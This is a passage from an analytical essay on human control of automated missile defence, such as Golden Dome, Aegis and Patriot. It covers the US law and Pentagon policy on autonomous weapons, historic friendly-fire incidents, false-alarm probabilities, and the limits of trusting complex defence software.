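Abrahamson's range of 40 to 100 seconds after launch also supports a stricter reading of the law, because it places the engagement decision during the attack rather than days earlier. OTA's description of a defence that would respond by itself once on the highest alert is not evidence against that reading, because OTA delivered the classified version of its study in August 1987, about three months before the law passed.

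Brilliant Pebbles is some evidence for a looser reading of the law. The programme adopted it while the law was in force, even though each interceptor would have chosen its own target. The managers presumably thought that one order to activate the constellation was enough. But that order could have come after a launch, so their choice doesn't show that they would have accepted an alert raised beforehand.

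The six-hour order is the hardest case. A person has decided that the defence should fire at a particular kind of target for a limited time, which is a much more specific decision than raising the alert. But the two decisions differ in degree. If six hours is acceptable, a lawyer could ask why six days is not, or why the order could not cover every region. A commander could even sign a standing order that takes effect whenever the alert goes up, and the defence would then work as it does in the automatic design, except that a commander had signed an order beforehand.

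### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon also has a general policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A defence that fires on a trigger rule meets this definition.

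If the commander chooses a plan after the launch, whether the defence counts as semi-autonomous depends on the order. A U.S. Senate bill defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has already selected. A defence ordered to attack the 14 missiles now on the screen could meet this definition. It probably could not if the order were to attack anything launched from a region during the next hour, because missiles that have not yet launched are hardly a specific group.

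The January 25, 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Each time, three officials must agree, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

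Some autonomous defences that have too little time for individual approvals are exempt from senior review. An operator must supervise the system, and it must attack objects rather than people. It must also be used for local defence of an installation, or of a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board, against time-critical attacks or attacks by large numbers of weapons at once. The exemption fits a battery of interceptors beside an air base or a warship that defends itself.

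A constellation of interceptors meets some of these conditions. Its targets are missiles, the attack is time-critical, and the exemption covers networked weapons located away from the installation they protect. But attacking a rocket over Asia to protect the whole United States is hardly "local defense". Golden Dome's boost-phase software would therefore need the senior review if it can choose its own targets.

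The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area that its commander intended, and to stop or obtain more input from the operator if it cannot. This requirement is difficult to meet in the boost phase because there is rarely time for more input, so in practice the software would have to stop. Designers would need to decide beforehand whether, for example, an interceptor should break off when its target leaves the area named in the order.

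Officials have described the policy as stricter than it is. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon stated in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive includes a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention, and such weapons do not have an operator in the loop in the usual sense. In the same statement, the Pentagon said that the operator and the chain of command, rather than the software, are responsible for lawful use, which fits the directive's text better.

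A newer version may have replaced the 2023 text. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise it within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week later, Gallego (2026) asked in a letter what would protect American and allied forces if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. The revision was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for a limited update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The 90 days ran out on September 3.

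The secretary of defense can have the directive rewritten, but only Congress can change section 224. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for 2027 would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law (the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). This would make the policy harder to abandon, but the phrase is much vaguer than "affirmative human decision", so section 224, passed in 1987, would remain the stronger protection for the boost phase.

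The armed forces' general doctrine, by contrast, is moving toward more automation. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the version approved in April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. Officials responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The doctrine covers targeting in general, and its prediction cannot override a statute. But if designers applied it to boost-phase interceptors, the software would initiate fire, which section 224 forbids.

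### Golden Dome's adjustable setting

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, thinks people should not make these decisions at all. She argues that massed missile attacks and salvos of hypersonic weapons (fast missiles that can manoeuvre) leave too little time for human input, so the command system has to decide without it (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). If she means that computers should assign interceptors to missiles, this follows from the arithmetic of large attacks, and hardly anyone disputes it. If she also means that no person should decide whether to open fire, an agency could not lawfully fund such a design for the boost phase unless Congress changed the law.

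General Guetlein's scheme of September 2026 is a compromise that uses human approval in peacetime and automation as the threat grows. SDI officials had a similar idea, with political approval in peacetime and delegation in a crisis, but Guetlein would pass authority to software as well as to a lower commander.

The most automatic setting raises the legal question again, because a person could select it before an attack and Golden Dome's software would then fire by itself. That design complies with section 224 only if selecting the setting counts as the decision to fire. Requiring a person to confirm the first shot at every setting would avoid the problem but lose some of the time that automation was meant to save.

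A defence with adjustable automation is also slowest in a surprise attack, because it will still be at its peacetime setting. The American Physical Society estimates that stopping one solid-fuel missile from North Korea takes 1,600 interceptors with no decision time and 3,600 with 30 seconds to decide. If the United States bought only 1,600, it could not rely on stopping even one missile at the peacetime setting. Commanders would then be under pressure to leave the defence on automatic all the time. A real choice of settings requires the larger constellation, so the government has to decide how much human control it wants before it decides how many interceptors to buy.

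The US Army has considered which decisions its software should return to people. In March 2025, Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile programmes, described the plan to Defense News. The Army would list everything that operators do at their consoles, identify the data behind each action and write down how those data lead to a decision. It would then program AI to make that decision. At certain "trigger points", the software would have to detect that it was not authorised to decide and return the decision to a person.

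Lozano mainly wanted to use fewer personnel. An Army launcher normally has a crew of two or three soldiers, while Golden Dome might use missiles in containers or in the ground that need a visit only every couple of weeks. Unlike a trigger rule, his trigger points take permission away from the software when something unusual happens. For example, the software might need a person's approval if a rocket rises from a site that has never launched a missile before.

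Having the software stop and ask a person in unusual conditions works well if the person has minutes to answer. In the boost phase, the software also needs a rule for what to do while it waits. If it doesn't fire, an attacker could try to create those conditions. If it fires when no answer comes, the person can only veto firing.

Gopalaswamy and Dant describe Guetlein's scheme as a slider and object that he has not explained who moves it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system then carries out by itself and which it rejects. They also ask what happens when an adversary learns what moves the slider. They argue that these are questions of authority as much as engineering, and that similar questions in nuclear command have been settled by doctrine and law rather than software.

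An adversary could exploit the slider in either direction. It could stay calm before a surprise attack, so that the defence remained in its slow peacetime mode. Or it could move forces until the Americans switched to automatic, and then launch cheap rockets so that the defence fired interceptors at them. The second tactic works best if the setting changes by a fixed rule, such as switching to automatic when a certain number of missile units leave their bases. A commander who can refuse to follow the rule is harder to manipulate, but also harder to predict for the software engineers and allies who have to plan around the setting.

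The chain of command that would set the defence's degree of automation was still unsettled in October 2026. JTF-Gold, which has about 100 people, now reports to US Northern Command rather than Space Command. ExecutiveGov reported that officials had not yet defined which assets the task force would manage. They planned a meeting late that month to divide the work among three operations centres, two in Colorado and one in Florida. Dividing the work would not settle which officer may raise the degree of automation, on what evidence or for how long.

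Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that the government has been buying sensors and interceptors but not the rules that connect them. In the contracts awarded so far, they found no requirement for such rules, a model to rehearse them or a test to prove them. They support Golden Dome and belong to the industry that would sell this work, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But the gap they describe is similar to the one the Eastport Study Group criticised in 1985.

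Their model for a solution is Israel's Home Front Command, which warns civilians of incoming attacks. A radar detection can set off a warning within seconds without human involvement, because officials wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. This shows that a country can accept automatic action under prepared rules. But a mistaken interception could destroy another country's rocket, which is more serious than sending people to a shelter for a few minutes. Golden Dome's officers would also lack Israel's experience of real attacks and would have to practise almost entirely on simulated ones.

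## Patriot and Aegis: crews that set firing rules in advance

American forces already have weapons that can fire under prepared rules, and some have seen a lot of combat. The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships against aircraft and missiles, and the US Army's Patriot system defends places on land. Aegis crews write many of their own rules, while Patriot crews have mostly worked with rules that engineers wrote years earlier.

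### How an Aegis crew writes its rules

The Navy calls its rules doctrine statements. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes them as if-then rules that operators load into the ship's command computer. They apply to tracks, which are objects that the radar is following. The conditions can include a track's range, bearing, altitude, course and speed, how close it will pass to the ship, its identity, and its reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment. This equipment queries an aircraft's transponder by radio. Friendly military aircraft answer with a secret code and airliners with a civilian one.

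*Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) reports that a board of the ship's officers and senior sailors starts writing the statements months before a deployment. They consider the mission and the weapons they expect to face, and the captain approves the result. When the ship arrives in the region, the crew tests the statements against real traffic. A key-operated switch cuts power to the weapons during the test, so the crew can safely find out whether a statement would have made the system fire at something harmless.

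Aegis has four modes:

| Mode | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the track | Works out the shot and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the shot | Decides and fires |
| Auto SM | Does more of the preparation | Must still act before the weapon fires |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the rule | Watches and can stop it |

The captain can use different modes for different threats, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles. Crews also prepare packages of rules for attacks too large to handle one missile at a time. The captain can activate a whole package with one button, and no one else may do so unless a written order delegates the authority to the officer running the fight.

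Captain Galluch, who had commanded the USS Ramage, demonstrated the modes to Scharre in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, Semi-Auto cut that by more than half, and Auto-Special fired within a few seconds. But even in Auto-Special, nothing could fire until an officer turned the key, and the officer turned it back right after the launch. Galluch also had the crew destroy one of the simulated interceptors in flight. On deployments, Galluch had spent months in the Persian Gulf with rules ready but none active.

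### One rule applied to three tracks

Suppose a captain expects cruise missiles from a hostile coast to the east. With invented values, the rule might be:

IF a track

- is in the air, on a bearing between 030° and 120°
- is less than 25 km away and below 100 m
- flies faster than 250 m per second on a course that will pass within 3 km of the ship
- gives no friendly IFF reply

THEN fire two interceptors at it in Auto-Special mode.

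The radar first detects a cruise missile 28 km away on a bearing of 070°, flying at 300 m per second and 15 m above the sea. It meets every condition except range, which it meets 10 seconds later. If the software takes 3 seconds to fire and the interceptors average 900 m per second, they reach the missile about 18 km from the ship. If they miss, the crew has another minute before impact.

A crew that starts a manual shot at the same 25 km and takes 50 seconds would intercept the missile about 7.5 km away. That leaves 25 seconds, too little for a second manual shot. A missile flying at 1 km per second would hit the ship after 25 seconds, before the crew could fire even one manual shot. For some threats, OTA put the time at only 15 seconds.

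The third track is a friendly jet coming in to land on an aircraft carrier, at 300 m altitude and 80 m per second. The rule does not apply to it, because it is too high and too slow. But if the captain also wants to stop attack drones, the crew might raise the altitude limit to 500 m and lower the speed limit to 40 m per second. The jet could then meet every condition except the last, so its safety would depend entirely on the IFF equipment.

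### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter and warned it several times by radio. When it did not reply, the captain ordered the crew to fire.

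Montgomery relates that investigators found Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft's civilian IFF code and steady climb, but the Vincennes crew attributed a military code to it and misreported its altitude. The captain of another American warship 18 nautical miles away, with a less advanced radar, correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat. The error therefore lay with the crew, who were watching too many things at once and expected an attack.

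They also had much more time than a boost-phase commander would. The captain decided 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat, which is longer than the burn time of a modern solid-fuel missile. He spent most of that time on the speedboats and had little left to check the crew's reports.

Scharre argues that more automation might have prevented the disaster, because a system following well-written doctrine should not have fired at an aircraft flying a commercial route and sending a civilian code. The cruise missile rule above would have ignored an airliner climbing towards 14,000 feet. But a rule can also depend on the identity operators assign to a track. If the crew had entered "F-14" and the rule relied on that entry, the software could also have fired on the airliner.

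### Patriot's two modes

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot; in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, or put the launchers on standby to prevent them from firing. The software labels each track by comparing its speed, altitude and, for aircraft, transponder signal with stored profiles. A trained crew can question a label, but in 2003 it could not rewrite the rules the software used to assign labels.

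In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, reports that a contractor's engineer said they had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard. The United States briefly deployed Safeguard in the 1970s to defend against long-range missiles. Once someone gave it permission to start, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a nuclear war at the edge of space, but not for Patriot, which works in lower airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

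When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for the semi-automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war and, by Hawley's account, began to rely on automatic operation while reducing its crews' training and experience.

### The 2003 shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first, in March, was a British Tornado. The software labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. According to Scharre, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire.

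The Register (2004) reported that Britain's defence ministry found the Tornado's IFF had failed. The ministry also blamed an inexperienced Patriot crew that relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped identify the aircraft. With incomplete data, the classification rule gave the wrong answer, and nobody corrected it.

After that, commanders wanted to check each target again before firing, so they put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. On April 2, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer supervising several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but a battery in automatic mode fired as soon as a launcher was available. With no missile to find, the interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed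 it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The false track was a data error, but the shot also depended on the combination of two settings. Standby served as an improvised approval step, and a single order both raised the battery's readiness and gave it permission to fire. Raising the alert status in OTA's boost-phase design could have done both as well. If Patriot had had a separate step for weapons release, the director's order would have raised the battery's readiness without permitting it to fire, as the director intended.

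In a third incident, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, but the battery did not fire. The F-16's pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three cases. According to Montgomery's summary, the board found that IFF performed poorly, the crews lacked a shared picture of the airspace, and Patriot's software and procedures suited heavy missile attacks rather than the conditions in Iraq. The board recommended more operator control over major actions. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board called the problem behind the incidents "not exactly a surprise" and could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

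The conditions mattered so much because, when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a rule that is rarely wrong about any one aircraft can be wrong about a large share of the targets it selects. By the board's figures, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in the first 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot's two mistaken shots amounted to only about one per 20,000 sorties, although most of those aircraft probably never flew near a battery. But they made up 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent.

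### Training crews to own their rules

According to Scharre, an Aegis rule reflects the captain's intent, while a Patriot rule reflects the intent of its designers and testers, and the crew may not fully understand it. Authority also differs between the two systems. Galluch had 18 years of experience before he took command of a ship, which gave him the sole power to activate doctrine.

Aegis crews also use their system every day at sea, where they see how it responds to real traffic. Hawley told Scharre that Patriot crews train in a "sham environment" and that the Army judges commanders by how many trained crews they have ready, which discourages difficult exercises. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley writes that training before 2003 rewarded rote drills and that soldiers leave the job before they become really good at it.

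After 2003, the Army accepted that the system can be wrong, added checks before firing, and taught trainees how to question the system's labels. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training courses were not much longer, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

The Navy's advantage is probably smaller than this contrast suggests. Serving and former Aegis operators told Montgomery that they did not trust the system to fire by itself, partly because people do not understand how the doctrine statements interact. The people who wrote the statements may understand each one but not the combined effect of twenty active at once. The habit of keeping the key turned off reduces this risk, but it does not help when the person holding the key is mistaken.

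### USS Gettysburg, 2024

When Scharre's book appeared in 2018, the Navy had gone almost thirty years without another accident like the one on the Vincennes. That record ended in the Red Sea on the night of December 21–22, 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first interceptor hit one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, as Air Force Times reported in *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

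The ship had just helped fight off drones and cruise missiles from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Its crew mistook the first jet for another cruise missile and thought all friendly aircraft had landed.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only human causes: too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion in the group. The full report also describes equipment failures. The IFF system failed repeatedly without the sailors on watch knowing, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the data network on which aircraft and ships share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew had also reduced radar coverage while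 a helicopter landed.

Investigators still put the most blame on the captain, the human in the loop who decided to fire. They found that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available, and that the crew relied too much on the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, 2025).

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, put more blame on the software. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published months before the investigation, he wrote that Aegis will not fire at an aircraft that gives the correct secret reply. This prepared rule should have saved the jet. But Eyer's unnamed sources said the command software had faults the Navy had not disclosed to the ship, and that it held up three kinds of message that could have identified the aircraft.

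The Navy later confirmed part of this. Officials told TWZ and other outlets that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident fixing Aegis deficiencies.

According to Eyer, the crew was following a rule that, with the group under attack, its ships were to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly." That rule makes sense if friendly aircraft can reliably identify themselves, but it makes every friendly aircraft a target if the IFF stops working. The first error was in the data, the rule made its consequences much worse, and the people on watch missed other signs that could have stopped the shot.

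Officers above the ship in the chain of command could have vetoed the shots, but that safeguard failed too. According to Air Force Times, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both interceptors within about a minute.

### The 2026 war with Iran

Friendly fire has continued in the war with Iran. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, Ryan reported in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. All six crew members survived. US Central Command gave no cause in its first statement, so it is not yet clear whether a rule, faulty data or a person was responsible.

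On December 4, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). The incident did not involve Aegis or Patriot.

### Does poor training explain the failures?

Hawley blames the 2003 shootdowns mainly on the Army, arguing that it trusted the automation naively and did not prepare its crews to supervise it. In this view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules on human control. Hawley's 1992 working paper on the dangers of automated air defence gives this view some support, and is better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards. By Hawley's own account, a member of the Army's investigation said twelve years later that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

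The main rival explanation is bad identification equipment. In a 2003 briefing, the Army said exercises had already shown that crews could positively identify too small a share of aircraft (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). This explains the Tornado well, since a working IFF reply would probably have prevented the shot. It explains the F/A-18 much less well, because the battery fired at a false ballistic missile track, and crews don't expect a ballistic missile to answer an IFF query. A crew that understood what "ready" meant in automatic mode could have prevented that shot, so Hawley's explanation fits it better.

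The two Aegis cases show that neither poor data nor a weak training culture is enough to explain the errors. The Vincennes had good data and still shot down an airliner. The Gettysburg belonged to the service with the better training culture, but its crew still accepted a wrong picture, much as the Patriot crews had. However, a crew can know its own rules well without knowing how the aircraft around it will behave, and the Gettysburg had worked with its carrier group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. One official in the group complained that they had sailed together for just two days of joint training.

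Montgomery concludes from the Vincennes that crews should trust the machine more, especially as faster missiles leave less time to check. More trust would have saved the airliner but would not have helped the Gettysburg, whose crew already trusted its displays too much. A quick way to tell whether the data were sound would have helped in both cases. For example, the console could show that the IFF has failed and automatically suspend any rule that treats a missing IFF reply as evidence of an enemy.

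### What carries over to intercontinental missiles

The Navy's way of testing rules carries over best to boost-phase defence. Operators could connect a trigger rule to the live sensors, disable the interceptors and see which real launches the rule would have fired at. But they would learn more slowly than an Aegis crew near a busy airport, which can test its rules on hundreds of aircraft in days. At the 1980s rate, they would see about 500 launches a year. After a full year without a mistake, they could say with 95 percent confidence only that the rule misjudges fewer than about one launch in 170. Showing that it misjudges fewer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 launches without a mistake, or 60 years.

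Test launches also can't replace the experience of a real attack. The Houthis tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times in a little over a year, and the Navy sent over 30 warships into sustained combat. Even so, an IFF fault that affected the whole fleet got attention only after a jet was lost. A defence against intercontinental missiles would have no earlier battles in which to find such a fault.

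An abort order could be more useful against long-range missiles, because the interceptors fly for longer. In the earlier example of a missile that burns for 180 seconds, an interceptor can fly for up to 135 seconds. If it could receive an abort order in flight, the commander could fire at once and keep checking for another minute or more. That would waste some interceptors on false alarms, but it would not shrink the area they can reach. An abort order would not satisfy the 1987 law if the software fired first. Past incidents are also discouraging, because the Patriot director did not abort the interceptor that hit the F/A-18, and the Gettysburg's superiors took minutes to react.

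The mix of friendly and hostile objects also differs. In a mass nuclear attack, nearly every rising missile is hostile, which is why Hawley accepts near-complete automation for Safeguard. On an ordinary day, none of the launches is an attack, so the mix is even worse than it was over Iraq. A rule that works well in a mass attack may be dangerous on an ordinary day, so the commander needs different rules for each.

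Engineers can trace a mistake by Aegis or Patriot back to a particular rule or input. The policy group ARI argued in April 2026 that they cannot do this with machine-learning software, which learns its own rules from examples and can fail unpredictably in conditions those examples did not cover. If Golden Dome uses such software to classify launches, officers could still set the number of launches that permits firing. But they could not read the rule that decides what counts as a launch, and there would be few real attacks to train the software on.

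## False warnings, unforeseen attacks and software errors

On an ordinary day, a commander who sees an attack warning should expect it to be false. Real attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system will produce far more false alarms than true ones.

### False warnings

Suppose that in any given hour there is a 1 in 10 million chance of an attack and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, and that the sensors detect 99 percent of attacks. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

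(0.99 × 0.0000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.01

The system raises a false alarm about once every 11 years, and an attack comes about once every 1,100 years, so about 1 percent of alarms are real.

If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 10,000 per hour, about 91 percent of alarms are real, even though the sensors are no better. This is a good reason to let a plan fire more readily at a higher alert status. However, a crisis may also cause more false alarms, because both sides move forces, hold exercises and switch on equipment they rarely use. If false alarms become ten times as frequent, only about half of the alarms are real.

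A second sensor can help a great deal. Suppose it confirms 99 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. Then, even on an ordinary day, a confirmed alarm is real about 91 percent of the time. But this works only if the two sensors make mistakes for different reasons. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both, such as a fault in a computer they share, a confirmed alarm is real only about 9 percent of the time.

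Shared faults caused two of the best-known false alarms of the Cold War. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks, and at other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

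On June 3, 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed missiles coming from submarines. The number of missiles kept changing in ways that made no sense. Bomber crews started their engines, but NORAD's sensors showed no attack. A faulty chip in a communications device had caused the false warning.

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite sensor falsely indicated five American missiles, apparently because sunlight reflected from clouds resembled rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

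People caught all three errors with information that the alarm did not contain. Software could have caught the 1979 and 1980 errors in less than a second by comparing each display with the raw sensor data. Petrov's judgement is harder to automate. OTA's hypothetical trigger rule fires at the fourth launch, so the five launches reported to Petrov could have set it off. Petrov had several minutes, whereas the SDI timeline left the commander 28 seconds. A ground radar can't confirm a distant launch that quickly, because the missile is still below its horizon. A boost-phase defence would therefore need a second satellite with a different kind of sensor or at least a different viewing angle.

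### What a mistaken shot costs

Supporters of SDI argued that a false alarm matters much less for a defence than for a nuclear force. The Heritage Foundation wrote in 1989 that the weapons would pose little or no threat to people on Earth. Interceptors that flew towards the ground by mistake would burn up in the atmosphere, and Brilliant Pebbles, the small autonomous interceptors then planned, would carry no explosives.

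The argument has real force. Let c be the cost of a mistaken shot as a fraction of the cost of letting a real attack through. If firing would stop the attack, it makes sense to fire whenever the probability of an attack is above

c ÷ (1 + c).

If mistakenly firing an interceptor does a thousandth as much harm as missing an attack, firing is justified when the chance of a real attack exceeds about 0.1 percent. An ordinary alarm, with a 1 percent chance of being real, would then justify firing interceptors, but it would not justify launching nuclear missiles in reply.

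If a missile defence had responded to the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, its interceptors would probably have found nothing to hit, and the main loss would have been the interceptors themselves. Mistaking a harmless rocket for an attack would be worse. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that an unsafe defence might destroy a satellite, a space station or a space shuttle. Clearing peaceful rockets in advance reduces this danger, but the notice has to reach the operators. In January 1995, Russian radar operators who had not received Norway's announcement of a research rocket launch thought the rocket might be an American missile.

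A rival's leaders might also take the defensive fire for the start of an attack on their satellites, which would detect many rocket motors igniting in orbit. OTA noted that if both superpowers had comparable defences in space, each might have a strong incentive to strike the other's defences first. Neither would then have much time to decide whether a volley was a mistake.

This risk can reverse the result. Suppose that a mistaken volley has a 1 in 50 chance of starting a nuclear war that does as much harm as the missed attack. The threshold for firing then rises to about 2 percent, and an ordinary alarm no longer justifies it. A defence that fired at every alarm would start a war about once in 570 years, twice as often as the attacks it is meant to stop. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the 1 in 50, which nobody knows. But the example illustrates how a shot can be harmless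 to people below and still be too dangerous to leave to a peacetime trigger rule.

### Attacks that nobody planned for

A plan covers only the attacks its writers imagined, because programmers can write rules only for cases they think of. Adams's 1990 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, gives an example. An order to shoot down Soviet missiles seems clear if only Soviet missiles exist, but programmers have to decide how the software should tell a Soviet missile from another country's, and what it should do about one heading for East Germany.

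Some of the assumptions are hidden in technical settings. OTA's launch-detection algorithm, for example, ignores any source of radiation below a set brightness. If an enemy built a missile with an exhaust dimmer than that, the software would not count any launches, and even a sensible trigger rule might never apply. OTA also warned designers not to assume that the defence would be on alert when an attack came, because it might have to go from peacetime to battle in seconds.

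An enemy that knows a rule can avoid triggering it. In OTA's example, the system arms after three launches within a minute. An attacker could launch ten missiles 31 seconds apart, taking 279 seconds and never launching more than two in any minute. If each missile carried ten warheads, 100 warheads would be on their way without arming the system.

People would notice such an attack, and its slow pace would give them minutes to take over, although the first missiles would have burned out by then. Designers could also add a second rule, for example to fire at the fourth launch in any ten minutes. But a rule that counts launches over a longer period is more likely to react to an exercise or to several test launches on the same day.

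Secrecy is another remedy, because attackers who don't know whether the threshold is two launches or eight can't safely plan to stay below it. OTA listed an opponent's knowledge of the software's algorithms among the security breaches that could defeat a weapon system. But the programmers and operators have to know the rules, and some might reveal them. A rival could also learn from test launches. At higher alert levels, the satellites in OTA's description would uncover their sensors and warm up their weapons, which another country might be able to observe.

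An attacker could also provoke the defence into firing too early. The American Physical Society describes a constellation of 4,000 interceptors that is just large enough to stop ten Hwasong-15 missiles. At the worst moment for the defence, only about ten of those interceptors are within reach of the launch site. If the plan fires two at each rocket, five cheap rockets would use up all ten. Real missiles launched half a minute later would face only the few interceptors that had since come into range.

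Holding back a fifth of the ten interceptors would help, but that is a reserve of only two. The software could also ignore rockets that look too small to be intercontinental missiles. The attacker would then have to use more convincing decoys, such as old missiles without warheads. These cost more, but many countries with missile forces already have them.

Planners can look for such weaknesses by having a separate team play the enemy in thousands of simulated attacks. This is probably the best general remedy, because the team is trying to break the plan rather than confirm it. Still, the team may share the planners' assumptions about what the enemy can build. OTA pointed out that the usual way to check a simulation is to compare its predictions with reality, which is hard to do with countermeasures nobody has seen.

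Correcting a weakness also means changing the plan or its software, and each change can introduce new errors. Adams reports estimates that correcting a known software error has a 5 to 50 percent chance of creating another, so removing 100 errors would take between about 105 and 200 corrections. OTA thought that changes to complex systems eventually add errors faster than programmers can remove them, and programmers then have to rewrite the software. The Soviet Union would partly have controlled the pace of these changes, since each new countermeasure could require another change. A country that found an effective countermeasure might be tempted to attack before the defence adapted.

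### David Parnas's argument

A plan that fits the attack exactly can still fail if the software that carries it out has an error. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned over this problem in June 1985 from the panel that became known as the Eastport Study Group. He had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years and did not object to weapons research in general. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software SDI needed.

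He began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. A beam normally bends slightly more under slightly more weight, so an engineer can test a few loads and infer a lot about the loads in between. In software, a small change in the input can produce a completely different result, so a program that handles 99 missiles correctly may fail at 100.

Testing every case is also impossible, even for simple programs. OTA cited the computer scientist John Shore, who calculated that testing every possible sum on a calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers would take about 1.3 billion years at one sum per second.

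Parnas then argued roughly as follows:

1. *Nobody can know the requirements.* The software has to recognise missiles, warheads and decoys whose behaviour is unknown until the battle. Programmers have to make assumptions about them to decide how often to take measurements and what to filter out as noise. If the enemy changes something on the day, the errors may be subtle but fatal.
2. *Nobody can test the system realistically.* Even small changes to aircraft software require tests on the ground and in flight, and errors still appear in combat. A strategic defence would never get the equivalent of a flight test.
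3. *Nobody can repair it during the battle.* The armed forces make software reliable partly by correcting it in use. Programmers have flown to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A nuclear attack would be over too soon for this.
4. *So nobody can justifiably trust it.* The first real use would also be the first realistic test, and the country would have to rely on the result.

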